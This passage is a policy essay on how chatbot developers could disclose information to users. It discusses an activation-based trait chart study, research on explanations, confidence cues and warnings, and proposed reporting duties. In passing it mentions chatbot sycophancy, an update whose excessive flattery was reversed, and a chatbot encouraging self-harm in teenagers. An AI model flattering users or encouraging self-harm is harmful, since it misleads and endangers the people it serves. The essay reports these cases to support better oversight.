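More disclosure helps users only if it changes what they do. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested an unusually direct form of disclosure, a chart based on a chatbot's activations that showed the traits it was likely to have, such as empathy or sycophancy. They asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot that ran on a small version of Meta's Llama. Of these, 42 saw the chart for their chatbot before a ten-minute chat, and the others chatted without it. Everyone could go back and change their instructions.

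In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn compares the chart to a brain scan. To make it, the researchers told the model to show a trait, then to show the opposite, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. This gave a list of numbers, *b*, for each trait. They then took the activations *a* at the end of a user's instructions and measured how far they pointed in the same direction:

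trait score = (*a* · *b*) / |*b*|

Suppose each list has only two numbers, with *b* = (3, 4) and *a* = (2, 1). The score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. If the highest score for that trait were 5, the chart would show this score as 40%.

Everyone also predicted their chatbot's traits before any chart appeared. For 11 of 15 traits, the predictions differed significantly from the readings. People expected more empathy and honesty than the readings showed, and less sycophancy. However, the researchers did not compare the predictions with how the chatbots later behaved, and some of the readings were poor. When they tested instructions calling for different levels of hallucination, the requested level explained only 34% of the variation in the hallucination score.

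People rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, but it had no measurable effect on their chatbots. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't, and the two groups' finished chatbots had similar traits. The people who saw the chart also felt no better able to predict unwanted behaviour.

They did trust their chatbots more afterwards, at 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13. Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but the evidence is weak. Trust did not rise significantly more in one group than in the other over the session, and the difference in trust afterwards was the only significant result among ten comparisons of the survey answers. If the chart had no effect on any of the answers and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.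 If the effect is real, it is a reason for caution, because people gained confidence in the chatbot without feeling any better at predicting it.

Ten minutes on an easy task may have been too short to show a benefit. The researchers suggest longer studies and tasks where a particular trait would do obvious harm.

### Explanations, confidence and warnings

Chatbots already give users explanations, expressions of doubt and warnings. These help if they make people accept more of a chatbot's right answers or fewer of its wrong ones. For yes-or-no questions, let *c* be the share the chatbot gets right, *r* the share of its right answers that the user accepts, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that the user accepts. Then

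user's accuracy = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *w*)

Something that raises *r* and *w* equally has made the user more trusting but no better at spotting errors.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that people given an AI's explanation were more likely to accept its advice, whether or not it was correct. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same with a language model in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues report that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

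An explanation is more useful when it makes an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help. People relied less on the AI's wrong answers when explanations made checking an answer much less work than solving the maze. In Kim's 2025 experiment, people also relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources.

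Statements of confidence have helped users more than explanations have. In an earlier experiment by Kim and other colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right, though they still accepted some of its errors. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the probability the model had given to its answer, which a developer can measure without being able to explain it.

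General warnings can make users worse off. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested a disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people. The measures reduced reliance on wrong answers but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and a user accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The user then correctly accepts or rejects 80% of the answers. A warning that lowers both acceptance rates by ten percentage points reduces that to 74%. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, the same warning would reduce the user's accuracy by nine points instead of six, so blanket warnings become more harmful as chatbots improve.

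In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that force people to think for themselves, for example by making them decide before they see the AI's answer. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that judges its chatbot by users' ratings would be unlikely to adopt them.

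### What developers could owe users

A disclosure is most useful if it would be different for a worse product and if it reaches someone who can act on it, whether or not that person is the user. Hospitals have committees that read about software before they buy it, and journalists, consumer groups and schools could do the same for chatbots.

**Failed tests.** Developers already have the results of failed tests and publish some of them. Users could act on results that describe ordinary situations. For example, Botas and colleagues found that models defer more when given a task, so a user who knew this could ask about a claim before requesting a poster about it. Few people could do anything with a sandbox result. Details of a failed security test can also help attackers, so a developer should be able to withhold them until it has fixed the problem. A duty to list every failure would punish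 thorough testing, because a company that tests more will find more failures. A regulator could avoid this by naming a core set of tests for every large developer to report, and replacing them often enough that models can't simply learn them.

**Uses to avoid.** Developers know from tests and complaints about some uses that people should avoid, but they can't list every one. Lawyers would probably make the list far too long, since a company that warns against everything is harder to sue. The European Commission also worries about "banner blindness", people's habit of ignoring notices they see all the time. It would be better to put warnings only on selected answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 medical answers, of which 50 are wrong. A warning on every answer means 20 warnings for each error. If 30 of the errors are among the 100 answers where the model's confidence is lowest, warning only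 on those means about three warnings for each error among them. The other 20 errors would carry no warning, so users would also have to know that an answer without one can be wrong.

Telling users about changes to a chatbot's model or instructions is the easiest duty to justify. Developers already have to keep track of versions so that they can restore an old one, as OpenAI did in April 2025. If users were told about changes, someone who uses a chatbot for the same work every week could retry a few familiar examples after each one, and someone who noticed strange flattery would know that an update had just gone out. SB 53 requires a new report only after a substantial modification, which may not cover an update like the one OpenAI reversed and almost certainly doesn't cover a new system prompt. Publishing the full system prompt could help people get around safeguards, although Anthropic has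 published the prompts for its Claude apps since 2024. A date and a plain description of the change would reveal much less. To avoid constant notices, the developer could keep a complete log in the settings and alert users only when its tests show a noticeable change in behaviour.

**Outside review.** A developer knows who examined its model, which version they saw and what access they had. It could easily publish these details, but it should also include the reviewers' main conclusion in the reviewers' own words, since the review may be unfavorable. Users could then compare products if the reviews were similar enough. A proposed successor to New York's RAISE Act would help by requiring independent audits by state-licensed auditors, as StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports.

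**Incidents.** A developer knows only about the incidents that it has detected or users have reported, which may be a small part of the total. Parents and schools could use a report that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm in long conversations with teenagers. The security objection is strong only until the developer fixes the fault, so New York could keep a report secret at first and publish a summary later. It would also need to set the threshold for reporting lower than a catastrophe, for example at any fault that led a developer to withdraw an update. Raw counts would be a poor way to compare companies, because the company with the most users or the best monitoring would report the most incidents. As with Waymo's crashes, readers would need to know how much people used the product.

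**Limits on explanation.** Developers can truthfully tell users that they cannot explain most of a chatbot's individual answers. Saying so would take almost no effort, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the leading chatbots, because it is true of all of them. It could keep users from taking a chatbot's account of its own reasoning at face value, which is a common mistake. A short note beside such an account would reach users just when they were about to rely on it.
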